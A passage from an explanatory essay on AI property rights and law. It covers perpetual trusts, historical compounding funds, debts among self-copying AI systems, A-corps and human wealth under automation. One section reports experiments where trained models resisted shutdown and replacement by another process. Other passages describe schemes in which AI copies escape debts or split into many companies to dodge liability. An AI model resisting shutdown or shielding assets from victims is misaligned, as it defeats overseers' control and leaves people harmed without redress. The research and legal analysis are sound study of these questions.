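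Many US states have abandoned or greatly relaxed the rule. South Dakota has allowed perpetual trusts since 1983, and Florida now lets a trust last 1,000 years. A married couple can put up to $30 million into such a trust without paying federal tax, and the money can then avoid estate tax at each later death. After three deaths in 90 years, the trust would hold about 4.6 times as much as the same fortune taxed at 40% each time. Humans can therefore copy part of an AI owner's advantage, but only on a limited starting sum. The oldest of these perpetual trusts are just over 40 years old, too young to show whether they can last.

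### Compound interest in practice

Earlier attempts to make money grow for generations have gone badly. Peter Thellusson, a London banker who died in 1797, left over £600,000 in a trust that would reinvest its income for the benefit of his eldest male great-grandchildren. His widow and children sued and lost. In 1800, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act, which generally stopped other estates from accumulating income for more than 21 years after the owner's death but left Thellusson's will in force.

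An actuary forecast that the Thellusson fortune would approach £3.7 million by 1825, before expenses. James Thellusson (2025), a descendant of the family, reports in *Maybe my father's Dickens tale wasn't fiction after all* that it was worth about £500,000 when the trust ended in 1859. By then, the family's disputes had produced more than 950 court orders. The disputes may have inspired the endless lawsuit in Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*.

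Lawyers' fees, which usually get the blame, can't account for all of the shortfall. According to an 1833 debate in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, legal and management costs had reached £178,827 in 36 years, or about £5,000 a year. The estate was earning about £25,000 a year by then. If it had always earned that much and the trustees had saved the other £20,000, they would have added £720,000 even without compounding. James Scarlett, who introduced the bill in the Commons, put the actual savings at less than £25,000. Members disagreed about where the rest had gone. William Tooke said that the family's convenience had guided every purchase of land, which may not have produced the best investments. The resulting law gave the family access to the income, so the fund had less to reinvest after 1833.

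When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young married tradesmen at 5% interest. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?* quotes his forecast that each gift would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, when the fund would be worth just over £4 million.

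Boston had $391,000 after the first century. At the exchange rate of Franklin's time, £1,000 was about $4,440, so the fund had returned roughly 4.6% a year. That was 0.4 percentage points below the 5% Franklin had expected, and it left the city with a third less money than he had forecast. Philadelphia had $172,350 in 1907, a return of about 3.2% a year and an eighth of what 5% would have produced. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares the final forecast of $36 million with the $6.5 million that the two funds held in 1991.

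The writer Michael Meyer said in an interview carried by KALW (2022), a San Francisco radio station, that Boston's manager focused on the final sum, while Philadelphia wanted the money to keep circulating among borrowers. Boston stopped making the loans and put money into the stock market. It ended up with more than twice as much as Philadelphia, but it abandoned Franklin's purpose.

Franklin had also assumed that every borrower would repay and that managers would work for free. History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class* lists defaults, market crashes, political corruption and lawsuits among the obstacles. The apprenticeship system that was supposed to supply the borrowers declined too.

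BenefitsPRO (2017), a trade publication, blames the politicians in charge. It notes that Boston's fund grew by 75% in the 1950s while a private charitable fund grew by 285%. This is weak evidence, because American shares did unusually well in that decade and the private fund may have owned more of them.

### Would an AI owner do better?

What follows is inference, because the histories of these funds do not cover AI. The clearest advantage of an AI owner is that, while it was still running, it could change its mind and move its money whenever its plan stopped working. After their deaths, Franklin could not tell Boston what to do when the apprentices disappeared, and Thellusson could not sell a bad farm.

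A lineage could also manage its investments without paying a trustee, but a copy that did nothing but manage money would still cost $20,000 a year to run at the subsistence wage. That is a trivial 0.02% of a $100 million fortune but 2% of a $1 million one, a larger annual share than the estate tax takes from a rich family.

Lawsuits by copies could be worse than the one over Thellusson's estate. His children went to court over money their father had earned, but a copy that started with nothing would remember earning the money itself, and there could be thousands of such copies. The lineage could reduce the risk of lawsuits by settling the terms before copying, or by making copies that don't care who holds the money.

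Politics is the hardest of these problems to escape. Parliament passed the Accumulations Act three years after Thellusson's death, when the growth of his fund was still a forecast and only his heirs had lost anything. An AI owner that announced a plan to save for 300 years would give legislators plenty of time to stop it.

An AI owner's purpose could also slow the growth of its wealth. If a developer trained it to help tradesmen, it might keep lending to them at 5% even when better investments were available, as Philadelphia tried to do. The funds that grow fastest tend to be those whose managers care most about growth, and an AI owner could easily care more about something else.

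### Programs that outlive their owners

If a human dies owning an AI system, the system passes to the heirs like a car or a house. Problems arise when nobody can find an owner. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that collects news stories, emails them to subscribers, takes their payments and pays for its own server. If the record of ownership disappeared, the newsletter would keep running as before.

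Company law may already allow something close to this. A founder can set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that makes it follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. A model statute that many US states have adapted dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Fagan, drawing on work by the law professor Shawn Bayern, argues that founders may be able to waive this rule, though its effect remains uncertain. New York's statute allowed 180 days unless the agreement specified another period.

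Fagan would apply the rule of ownership by connection even after a very long time. Suppose a corporation creates a program in 2025 that produces another program a century later. If the corporation still existed, it would own the new program. If it had dissolved and left no trace, anyone could claim the new program, as they could a wild animal. But a program on a private server would go to whoever has exclusive use of the server, much as bees can belong to the owner of the land where they nest.

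These rules are mainly meant to ensure that somebody pays the program's taxes and is responsible for the harm it does. A tax-filing program with no owner could undercut competitors that pay tax, and an owner might pretend to abandon a program while secretly collecting its profits. If breaking a program's encryption would cost more than the program is worth, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty for capturing it.

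Property without an heir normally goes to the state, but Fagan thinks this would be a mistake here because legal title would give the government no control over an encrypted program and would discourage anyone else from trying to capture it. The second point seems too strong, because a government could claim the title and still pay a reward to whoever found the program. Fagan's own rule would require changes to laws against hacking, and it could reward people for breaking into systems whose owners were merely hard to find.

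Copying also complicates the comparison with wild animals. In Fagan's example, if Crockett captures an elk before Houston does, the elk belongs to Crockett. But if a program has spread to several servers, each of them could capture a copy on the same morning. Each would then control a working program with the same skills, and perhaps the password to the same bank account. To give the program a single owner, the law would have to treat capturing one copy as capturing all of them, even though the others might still be running out of reach.

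Fagan considers giving such systems legal personality instead, so they could pay their own taxes. But a system that owned property could hide it by making untraceable copies, having them earn money and collecting the proceeds in secret, as a human owner might. Fagan therefore prefers an owner the authorities can find. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, by contrast, an AI lawyer whose creator had died would still own its savings, and a stranger who broke its encryption and took them would be stealing.

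## Contracts, debts and shared property among copies

An AI lawyer that can copy itself could escape a loan by giving its savings to a copy. Suppose it has $100,000 in savings and owes a bank $40,000. It makes one copy, gives the copy all its savings and stops repaying the loan. The original earns only a subsistence wage, so it has nothing the bank can take. The copy has the savings and remembers signing for the loan, but it did not exist when the bank made the loan.

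The original then gives careless advice that costs a client $60,000. The bank and the client now have claims totaling $100,000, the same amount the copy holds. How much they collect depends on which debts the law passes on to copies.

| Rule | Bank collects | Client collects | Copy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original owes | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Every copy owes everything | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
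| Debts follow assets | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| The parties agree in advance | $40,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The last row assumes that the bank made the loan on condition that any future copy would guarantee it.

If only the original owes the debt, the dishonest borrower's plan succeeds, and banks would charge all borrowers more to cover the risk. A bank that needs a 10% annual return and expects a quarter of its borrowers to do this and repay nothing has to charge about 47% interest. The client could have asked for proof of insurance before taking the advice, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van has no chance to ask. The rule does protect copies that had no part in a debt. This copy is a poor example, since the original planned the transfer before copying itself and the copy remembers planning it.

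If every copy owes the full amount of every debt, the bank and the client both get paid in full. If the lawyer makes nine copies, the bank gains, because ten earners now owe a loan that it priced for one. The rule is defensible for a loan that predates the copying, because all ten remember spending the money. It is much harsher for later debts, because a copy that had worked in another country for five years, without contact with the original, would still owe the client $60,000.

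If debts follow assets, a copy that starts with $10,000 can never lose more than $10,000 to its source's creditors, and one that starts with nothing owes nothing. This rule protects creditors poorly when much of the debtor's wealth is skill, as the lawyer's is. Suppose the lawyer had no savings and the bank had lent against its future earnings. It could make a copy and shut itself down, and the copy would keep earning from the same skill without owing the loan. Lawmakers could count skill as an asset, but then every copy of an indebted owner would start out in debt, which is close to making every copy owe the full amount.

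An agreement in advance is probably the cheapest solution for banks. They already restrict what corporate borrowers may sell or give away, and they could similarly forbid AI borrowers from copying themselves without the bank's consent. But an agreement binds only the parties to it. As Arbel and colleagues point out, private bargaining fails for accidents between strangers, who don't choose whom they deal with.

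### Credit for a whole lineage

Hanson considered this problem in 1994 because his hope that ordinary investors would profit from uploads depended on uploads repaying their loans. He suggested that lenders could refuse credit to an upload if any of its copies had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the whole family of copies at once. He noted that the law would have to allow either arrangement.

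Refusing credit to a defaulter's relatives works best in small lineages. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of deliberately defaulting in a given year, a lineage of ten has about a 1% chance of losing its credit that year, and a lineage of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The policy does little to deter a copy that cares only about itself and plans to shut down soon. It also lets such a copy extort its siblings. If losing access to credit would cost each of 999 siblings $1,000, a copy that owes $40,000 could threaten to default on purpose, and the siblings would do better to pay off its loan at about $40 each.

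Lending to the whole lineage makes the copies cover each other's failures. If each copy borrows $50,000 for hardware and has a 10% chance of repaying nothing, a bank that needs a 10% return has to charge about 22% on separate loans but could charge a large lineage only slightly more than 10%. Because the lineage now pays for the failures itself, the lower rate saves it money only if it is better than the bank at spotting or preventing them. It may well be, since its members know each other's habits from the inside. The arrangement breaks down if all the copies fail together, for example because a developer releases an AI that is a better lawyer than they are.

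In a footnote, Hanson also considered holding all copies responsible for the acts of any one of them, which he called viable but perhaps not optimal. If the punishment were a fine, copies could insure themselves against one another's offenses. For example, one of 1,000 copies with $10,000 each might cause a $500,000 loss. The victim would get $10,000 if only that copy were liable, but the full $500,000 if all the copies were liable, with each paying $500 if they shared the cost equally.

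With insurance, the careless copy loses $500 instead of $10,000, so it has less reason to be careful. An insurer could correct this by charging careless copies more, if it could tell them apart. Insurance also works only for fines. If the punishment for one copy's crime is to delete the whole lineage, no policy can compensate an innocent copy for its own deletion.

All of this assumes the lineage has money. Salib, a co-author of the proposal for AI property rights, told Filan in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law need not let an AI system go bankrupt. A court could instead make it pay off a large judgment from its earnings over many years. He added that bankruptcy was outside his expertise, and that the idea might not work for AI systems that earn little. An AI system on a subsistence wage has nothing left to pay with. If copies didn't inherit debts,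 a debtor could also escape its debts without going to bankruptcy court by making a copy and shutting itself down.

### Anna and Betty

Each of these rules treats all lineages alike, though some consist of rivals and others of close allies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law has to distinguish between the two kinds. In *How to Count AIs*, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. For some unexplained reason, Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves.

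If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. The law has to treat the twins as two people and punish whichever one did wrong. But suppose the twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, and neither minds which. Anna will then confess to everything Betty does, and may hand Betty all her property so that nobody can seize it. To deter these twins, the law has to punish both for what either does. (A Brazilian court once ordered identical twins to pay child support together, because a DNA test couldn't tell which was the father and neither would admit it.)

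The lawyer that moved its savings to a copy is like the second Anna if it doesn't care which of them has the money. Two copies that each save for their own purposes are like the first pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues conclude that liability has to depend on whether copies share goals. Treating rival copies as one agent punishes innocent copies without deterring guilty ones, while treating allied copies as separate agents lets them shift their money out of reach.

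Salib was less strict in the earlier interview with Filan. He pointed out that the law once treated a household as a single owner, with the father in control. He thought separate ownership was better, but said the old system hadn't collapsed. Filan suggested that the ability to communicate should count too. Salib agreed, because it would be bad to be responsible for contracts made by another half of yourself that you can't coordinate with. On that view, two copies with the same goals on opposite sides of the world might still need separate accounts.

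Goals are also hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues imagine two threads of the same model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Both might be fairly content with any flight being booked, or they might fight over the destination. A court could not tell from their weights which was the case. After one of them had caused harm, allies would have good reason to pretend to be rivals.

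### Keys and permissions

The A-corp is meant to produce the right grouping without anyone examining an AI system's goals. The company holds the property and owes the debts, and its AI manager holds the master key. A public registry records the company's owners and lists its public keys, which let anyone check that a message came from a holder of the matching secret key. Arbel and colleagues expect this check to take milliseconds.

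The registry can also publish the limits on what each of the company's other AI systems may do. A system might be allowed to trade one kind of asset but not another, to commit the company to at most $10,000, or to act only until a certain date. A transaction outside those limits would fail, just as a credit card payment fails when it exceeds the card's limit. Whatever an AI system does with a valid permission counts as the company's act. The company can't defend itself by blaming a disobedient copy, because the copy has no legal existence of its own.

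The trick at the start of this section doesn't work within a single A-corp. The company owes the $40,000 no matter how many lawyers it runs, and money transferred from one lawyer to another stays in the company. The company is also liable for the careless advice, so the client can collect too.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the manager's incentives will keep rivals out. An AI system that wants animals to suffer less, and doesn't mind who achieves this, can safely share the master key with an exact copy, but a system that wants to be the one to achieve it can't, because the copy would want the money for its own attempts. A manager that isn't sure about a newcomer would give it narrow permissions at first and widen them as trust grew. The manager could also hire an AI system with quite different goals by letting that system use a small part of the company's resources for its own purposes.

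Managers will sometimes misjudge a copy's goals. If two AI systems with conflicting goals both hold the master key, each has reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and it soon runs out. Over time, the surviving A-corps should be those whose managers agree on goals. Arbel and colleagues say that A-corps therefore "create markets for personal identity".

Copying also makes an A-corp spend its money faster, because a new copy brings no money with it. If each copy costs $20,000 a year and none earns anything, an A-corp with $100,000 can support one copy for five years or five copies for one year.

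### Thin capital and cheap new companies

The A-corp gives the law leverage over AI systems only if the A-corp has something to lose. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson discuss this condition in *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari had asked what anyone could do to an AI agent that has no money to lose and no body to imprison. He was responding to President Javier Milei of Argentina, whose government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to create companies run entirely by AI agents.

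In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that an A-corp has money to lose. The Argentine bill would make an automated company pay for harm its agents cause and require it to include "Automatizada" in its name. But the bill has no registry of keys and doesn't require disclosure of owners, so the three writers think a victim might never find out which company to sue.

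Finding the company doesn't help a victim if it has no assets. The human owners can withdraw its profits, and Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner might take everything and close it down. They add that the owner of a successful company might let the AI systems use some of its assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. They also favor limited liability, under which owners can lose only what they have invested, so an owner who expects trouble has a reason to invest as little as possible.

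Courts can make owners pay a company's debts in some cases, such as fraud or too little capital for the business, but they are often reluctant. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court refused to let the victim sue the owner personally on the facts alleged.

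AI systems would make this strategy easier, since a lineage can staff 100 companies as easily as one. Suppose a lineage manages $1,000,000 in a single A-corp and loses $500,000 of it because it causes that much harm. If it had divided the money equally among 100 A-corps, it would lose only $10,000 and the victim would go largely unpaid. With a registration fee of $100, the extra companies would cost about $10,000 to set up, so splitting pays if the chance of such an accident is above 2%.

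Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage AI systems from creating companies in large numbers, and note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. The comparison is not very reassuring, because AT&T would need people to run those subsidiaries, while an AI system could use copies of itself. A high minimum capital requirement would help more than a fee, but it would also keep out small, honest businesses.

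This is the same problem as with the second Anna and Betty. If the copies in all 100 companies want the same thing, taking $10,000 from one company barely affects what the copies can achieve together. To deter them, a court would have to decide that the companies share a goal. The A-corp was supposed to make that inquiry unnecessary. The registry would at least show whether the companies had the same human owner.

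Selection doesn't solve the problem either. It removes A-corps that run out of money, and an A-corp that leaves victims to bear its losses is less likely to run out. *The Static Agent Assumption* objects instead that the proposal assumes AI agents stay stable over time. A manager that trusted a copy in January might have reason to distrust it in June, after months of different work.

### Companies that split

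Courts already deal with debtors that divide themselves. Applying that law to AI copies is an inference, although Arbel and colleagues cite the law on voidable transfers for the case where Anna gives her property to Betty.

Under that law, which exists in some form throughout the United States, creditors can undo a transfer that a debtor made to cheat them. They can also undo one made without bad intent if the debtor got too little in return and couldn't pay its debts afterward. The bank in the opening example would have a strong case because the lawyer gave away everything for nothing. The client would have a harder case because the client's loss came later. The client would probably have to show that the lawyer meant to cheat its creditors or kept too little money for the work it was doing.

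The law on voidable transfers covers only assets that leave the debtor. Copying a skill takes nothing from the original, so there is no transfer to undo, and a creditor has no claim on what the copy earns later. This gap hardly matters with a human debtor, because the skill stays with the person who owes the money. But a debtor that can copy itself can shut down the original, which owes the money, while the copy keeps using the skill.

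A closer parallel is the divisional merger, which Texas law has allowed since 1989. One company divides into two or more and decides which of them gets each asset and each debt. Under the statute, this allocation is not a transfer, though creditors keep their existing rights. In the maneuver lawyers call the Texas two-step, a company puts its liabilities into one of the new companies, which then files for bankruptcy while the other continues the business.

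Johnson & Johnson did this in 2021 with tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder had caused cancer. The new company, LTL Management, received the claims along with a promise of up to about $61.5 billion to pay them. In January 2023, a federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because a company with that much support was not in financial distress. A judge dismissed a second attempt later that year, and in March 2025 a judge in Houston rejected a third, partly because of flaws in how the company had collected claimants' votes.

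Other companies have done better. Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos claims into a company called Bestwall in 2017, and a federal appeals court let that bankruptcy continue in 2025. The results so far have depended heavily on where a company files for bankruptcy.

The Johnson & Johnson case suggests that courts could let a lineage that divides itself assign all its debts to one copy, as long as the others promised to pay whatever that copy couldn't. Victims would then be no worse off than before the split, and they could be better off because copying, unlike dividing a company, gives the lineage more earners. If the other copies refused to make that promise, a court would have good reason to suspect that the lineage had split to avoid paying.

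### Copies that would give themselves up

Guarantees, keys and lawsuits cost money, and a lineage would need few such protections internally if its members didn't care which of them held the property. Shulman argued in a 2010 paper on superorganisms that such lineages would have large advantages over lineages of self-interested copies. He wrote about brain emulations, whose work varies greatly with fatigue and boredom. A lineage could save an emulation's state when it was working at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done.

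Suppose this raises output by half. At a subsistence wage of $20,000, the lineage could sell the same amount of work for about $13,300. At that price, a worker who insisted on continuing after each task couldn't earn enough to pay for new hardware. Shulman concluded that in a market where wages barely cover costs, even a modest advantage could let self-sacrificing lineages take over.

He listed other advantages. A lineage could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best one and delete the rest. It could replace its members before their values drifted apart. It could keep the price of a rare skill high by limiting how many copies it made, without needing a court to enforce the limit. A nation made up of such lineages might start a war that would destroy nine-tenths of its members, since it could replace them afterward.

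Developers already get the first of these advantages from AI systems. They start a fresh instance for a task and end it afterward, and the instance has no right to object. If every copy became an owner with a right to keep running, only lineages whose members were willing to stop would keep it.

Whether a copy is willing to cooperate depends on what it wants, and even exact copies may want different outcomes. Copies that just want a disease cured are allies, but copies of an AI that wants to be rich are rivals, because each wants the wealth for itself.

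Many copies might value their siblings' interests, but less than their own. Let *w* be how much a copy values a dollar for its siblings compared with a dollar for itself. It will give up something worth *C* to itself for a benefit worth *B* to them if *wB* > *C*. For example, a copy that values its own continuation at $5,000, and whose replacement would earn the lineage an extra $8,000, will agree to stop if *w* is above 0.625. A copy with *w* = 1 accepts any sacrifice that benefits the lineage on balance, while one with *w* = 0 accepts none.

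Shulman noticed that even a self-interested original has a reason to raise *w* in its copies. Suppose A is about to become B and C and cares equally about both. If B cares only about itself, it might spend $10,000 on lawyers to take $30,000 from C. B would gain $20,000, but A's two successors together would have $10,000 less. A would therefore want B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves, and might train them to do so before they parted.

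In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits at lower cost. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. It could accept this deal without loving its lineage. Emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them, and extending those rights to dealings between siblings would cost little more.

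Hanson also thought that maintaining shared values requires large sacrifices. Evolution and human organizations have produced strong loyalty in small teams but much less in nations. A lineage that keeps restarting from one saved state loses what its members learn at work, and a single state with good average performance may be worse at each task than a specialist. This second problem may be smaller for trained AI systems, since a developer can train one model on the work of many specialists.

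Hanson's case is strongest for ordinary business in a country with working courts. Contracts do less to stop piracy or war, and Shulman's loyal copies would have a real advantage there. Contracts also depend on the copy keeping to a deal that ends its life. Hanson allowed that selection would favor emulations that accept this peacefully to some extent, though probably much less than a superorganism would require.

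### How language models treat their copies

Recent experiments suggest that current models have no strong loyalty to their copies, but that developers can train some into them. Hao and Ho told models that a maintainer planned to shut them down, delete their weights and hand their work to another deployment. The original models approved in 47% of responses when the replacement was identical to them and in 58% when it was an unrelated model. Models trained to identify with their weights approved of an identical replacement 74% of the time and an unrelated one 18% of the time. Models trained to identify with their goal approved of an identical replacement 95% of the time.

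Training could also have the opposite effect. Hao and Ho proposed to models that their running process end and a new one with the same weights take over, which is roughly the sacrifice that Shulman's lineages require. Models trained to identify with a single running process rejected the proposal 52 percentage points more often than the original models did. Depending on its training, the same base model could therefore produce a lineage whose members accept replacement or one whose members resist it.

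Those models made their choices alone, but Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put groups of 9 to 25 agents into games that required a common decision. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes. In the other, they repeatedly voted to remove a member. Each group contained several agents from each of three to five models, so every agent played alongside others with the same weights. No agent gained anything by favoring others that ran on the same model.

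When the agents didn't know which model the others ran on, they showed no sign of siding with their copies. On a scale from 0 (factions unrelated to the models) to 1 (a perfect match), the scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. When labels revealed each agent's model, the scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.76. The factions made the groups less effective. The groups took 30% more rounds on average to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

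Del Giudice and colleagues then gave agents false labels, so that an agent's supposed relatives ran on different models. The agents sided with those who shared their label, even when the labels were colors. These agents had the same weights as their real copies but no shared memories, and they had no property to divide, so the experiment can't show how a lineage would manage a common fund. It does suggest that an outsider could win a lineage's trust just by claiming to belong to it, so a lineage that pooled its money would be wise to verify members by their cryptographic keys.

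## What happens to human owners if property law holds

If courts keep protecting human property, AI owners can still overtake humans in wealth by saving more. Suppose the world's total wealth grows a thousandfold while the human share falls from 99% to 1%. Humans then own about ten times as much as before, but how well they live depends on how prices change.

| What humans buy | Change in price | How much their wealth can buy |
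|---|---|---|
| Legal advice from copies | Falls to a tenth | 100 times as much |
| Cars | None | 10 times as much |
| Land | Rises a thousandfold | A hundredth as much |

Optimists expect most of what people want to be like legal advice or cars, which AI systems could help produce in much larger quantities. Pessimists point to land, whose supply is largely fixed, and to the many people who own no assets that could grow tenfold in value.

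### Getting richer while becoming marginal

Hanson made the optimistic argument in 1994. He expected copying to lower wages for humans as well as uploads, but to raise the total value of everything people can own, including real estate, company shares and the uploads' own ability to earn. A human who owned a little of each would lose their wage but gain more from investments. Hanson wrote that such people could "stop working, yet get richer and richer", while their descendants made up a shrinking share of the world's population and held a shrinking share of its wealth.

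His conditions were that most humans hold a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and that uploads spend a large part of their wages on repaying the loans. The repayment condition is easier to meet, since the AI lawyer on a subsistence wage of $20,000 already pays $15,000 of it to whoever financed its hardware. It is much less certain that ordinary humans will finance that hardware.

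A household that earns $60,000 a year in wages and $10,000 from a $200,000 investment fund has an income of $70,000. If competition from copies cuts its wages to $20,000, the fund has to pay out $50,000 a year to restore that income. If payouts grow by 20% a year, this takes about nine years. A household with a $20,000 fund and the same wages waits about 20 years, and a household with no fund never recovers.

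Hanson advised people who depend on wages to sell part of their future wages and invest the money or, failing that, to save more. The sale brings in much less once buyers expect wages to fall. A fifth of a $60,000 annual wage for the next 30 years is worth about $184,000 today at 5% interest. If buyers expect the wage to vanish after five years, they will pay only about $52,000. Hanson also worried that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into houses, and that people who failed to diversify would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

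Bostrom was more pessimistic. *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of his book, quotes him describing most humans as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", unable to afford the available anti-aging medicine. The discussion's organizer thought this unlikely, because humans would do quite well if they had some capital, didn't lose most of it to thieves or cleverer traders, and didn't reproduce too fast.

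### Barnett on the Malthusian objection

In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Critics of AI rights make a similar argument about AI copies. They say that if every copy has rights and resources are limited, a large number of copies must leave less for humans. Matthew Barnett, who favors giving AI systems legal freedoms, replied that the same argument applies to humans. A human population that grew by 1% a year would multiply by more than 10⁴³ in 10,000 years.

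Barnett thinks governments could cap the number of owners, human or AI, or leave the matter to property rights. When land or power becomes scarce, its price rises and making another copy is no longer profitable. Until then, new workers bring inventions, trade and economies of scale. Barnett says that standard economic models generally predict benefits for the existing population, especially those who own capital. He therefore expects humans to become richer even as their share of wealth falls. He compares them to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, many of whom prospered by investing in industry while their class lost its dominance.

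Barnett treats the speed of growth as the only difference between human and AI populations, but it matters a great deal. A human population growing 1% a year takes 70 years to double, while the machine workers in Hanson's growth model take about ten months. High prices discourage copying, but humans have to pay them too, and a copy can outbid a family for electricity without breaking any law or taking anyone's property.

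However, if humans own the power plants, a higher electricity price moves money from human buyers to human sellers, and sales to AI systems bring in extra. Humans as a group lose only if they buy more electricity from AI owners than they sell to them. The aristocrats did well partly because, unlike their farm laborers, they had land to rent out and money to invest.

A critic replied to Barnett that people want power and autonomy as well as wealth. Humans who are rich but own only a tiny share of the world's wealth might be comfortable but have little power or autonomy.

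### Growth against distribution

Salib and Goldstein compare AI property rights with the present system, in which companies own AI systems and everything they earn. In the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they concede that the rights would leave humans with fewer resources at any given time, but they expect the economy to grow faster if AI workers are free. If AI systems ended up consuming half of everything, humans would be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without the rights.

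If AI owners consume a share *s* of output and their freedom adds *g* to annual growth, humans break even after −ln(1 − *s*) ÷ *g* years. For example, if AI owners consume half of output and growth is two percentage points a year faster, humans break even after ln 2 ÷ 0.02, or about 35 years.

| Share consumed by AI owners | 1 extra point of growth | 2 extra points | 5 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
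| 10% | 11 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 69 years | 35 years | 14 years |
| 90% | 230 years | 115 years | 46 years |
| 99% | 461 years | 230 years | 92 years |

The table assumes that the AI share stays constant. In the earlier example, where humans consume 4% of their wealth a year and AI owners 1%, the human share eventually shrinks by about 3% a year. Two extra percentage points of growth could not make up for that, because humans gain in the long run only if the extra growth exceeds the rate at which their share shrinks.

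If AI owners took half of all output at once, humans would take 35 years to break even, and someone who was 50 at the start would be 85. A gradual rise in the AI share would hurt people alive at the start less, because some of the extra growth would arrive before most of the loss.

AI consumption in this argument should include only what AI systems that own property spend on their own goals. It should exclude the systems' power and hardware, because companies that owned the same systems would also have to pay for those. On subsistence wages, AI owners could hardly reach half of all consumption without income from capital.

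The average also doesn't show differences among humans. If companies own the AI workers, most of the output may go to a small group of shareholders, so ordinary people would have less to lose when AI systems start keeping their earnings. Salib and Goldstein would tax large concentrations of wealth, whether humans or AI systems hold them.

### Serfs, planners and collective farms

Salib and Goldstein use evidence from human history to argue that free AI workers would be more productive. They cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya's finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86% and its GDP by nearly 18%. They also cite Kornai's finding that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones. They add that after the Soviet Union collectivized its farms, the roughly 3% of sown land still in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's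 food.

A one-time gain of 18% would leave humans better off only if AI owners consumed less than about 15% of output. If AI owners consumed half, output would have to double just to keep humans from losing. A lasting increase in growth would have to come mainly from innovation, for which Salib and Goldstein argue more from incentives than from measurements. Unfree workers have little reason to invent things their owners will take, and slaveholders in the American South opposed technology that would have reduced the demand for labor.

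The Soviet and German comparisons apply poorly to AI. Soviet families used their private plots largely for vegetables, milk and meat, which need a lot of care but little land, and often fed their animals with fodder from the collective farm. East German power stations also had different equipment and managers, and operated without market prices, whereas companies that rent out AI systems already compete in a market. Salib and Goldstein doubt that OpenAI would let its best models work as researchers for a competitor such as Anthropic, but developers do rent models to a very wide range of customers.

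Serfdom is a closer parallel, because a serf's lord and an AI system's owner both take what the worker produces. But a developer, unlike a lord, can test many versions of a worker, keep the hardest-working one and run a million copies of it. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems with goals of their own to shirk when they gain nothing from working harder, and they think AI systems would be more difficult and expensive to monitor and punish than humans. If developers learn to train AI systems not to shirk, serfdom will be much weaker evidence of how they would behave.

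Copying also erodes the reward that is supposed to motivate a free worker. A copy that does 10% more work than its competitors on the same hardware earns $22,000 instead of $20,000 and keeps the difference. Once the other copies match it, the price of the work falls and the extra $2,000 disappears. Each copy still has a reason to outperform the others, as in any competitive market, but most of the lasting benefit goes to customers.

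### Most people own little capital

If human wealth grows tenfold, people who have none gain nothing from that growth. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Of the public shares that American households own, the wealthiest 1% hold 54% and the poorer half hold 1%. If everyone's shares grew tenfold in value, the average household in the poorer half would still hold only a fifth as much in shares as the average American household does today.

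People in the poorer half hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to gain value from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so homebuyers pay mostly for the building or for being near other people. If AI companies need land for solar panels and factories, the pasture may become far more valuable while a small plot in Kansas City does not.

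Small investors may also miss the best investments. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and Trammell and Patel expect many of the fastest-growing AI firms to stay private and so be open mainly to large investors. Over 20 years, $10,000 grows to about $67,000 at 10% a year and about $383,000 at 20%. An index fund of public companies is therefore a less complete hedge than Hanson's advice suggests.

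Automation could widen these gaps even before it replaces all labor. In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's (2019) model, automation increases inequality by raising the return on wealth, on top of its effects on wages.

### Why the gap might keep growing

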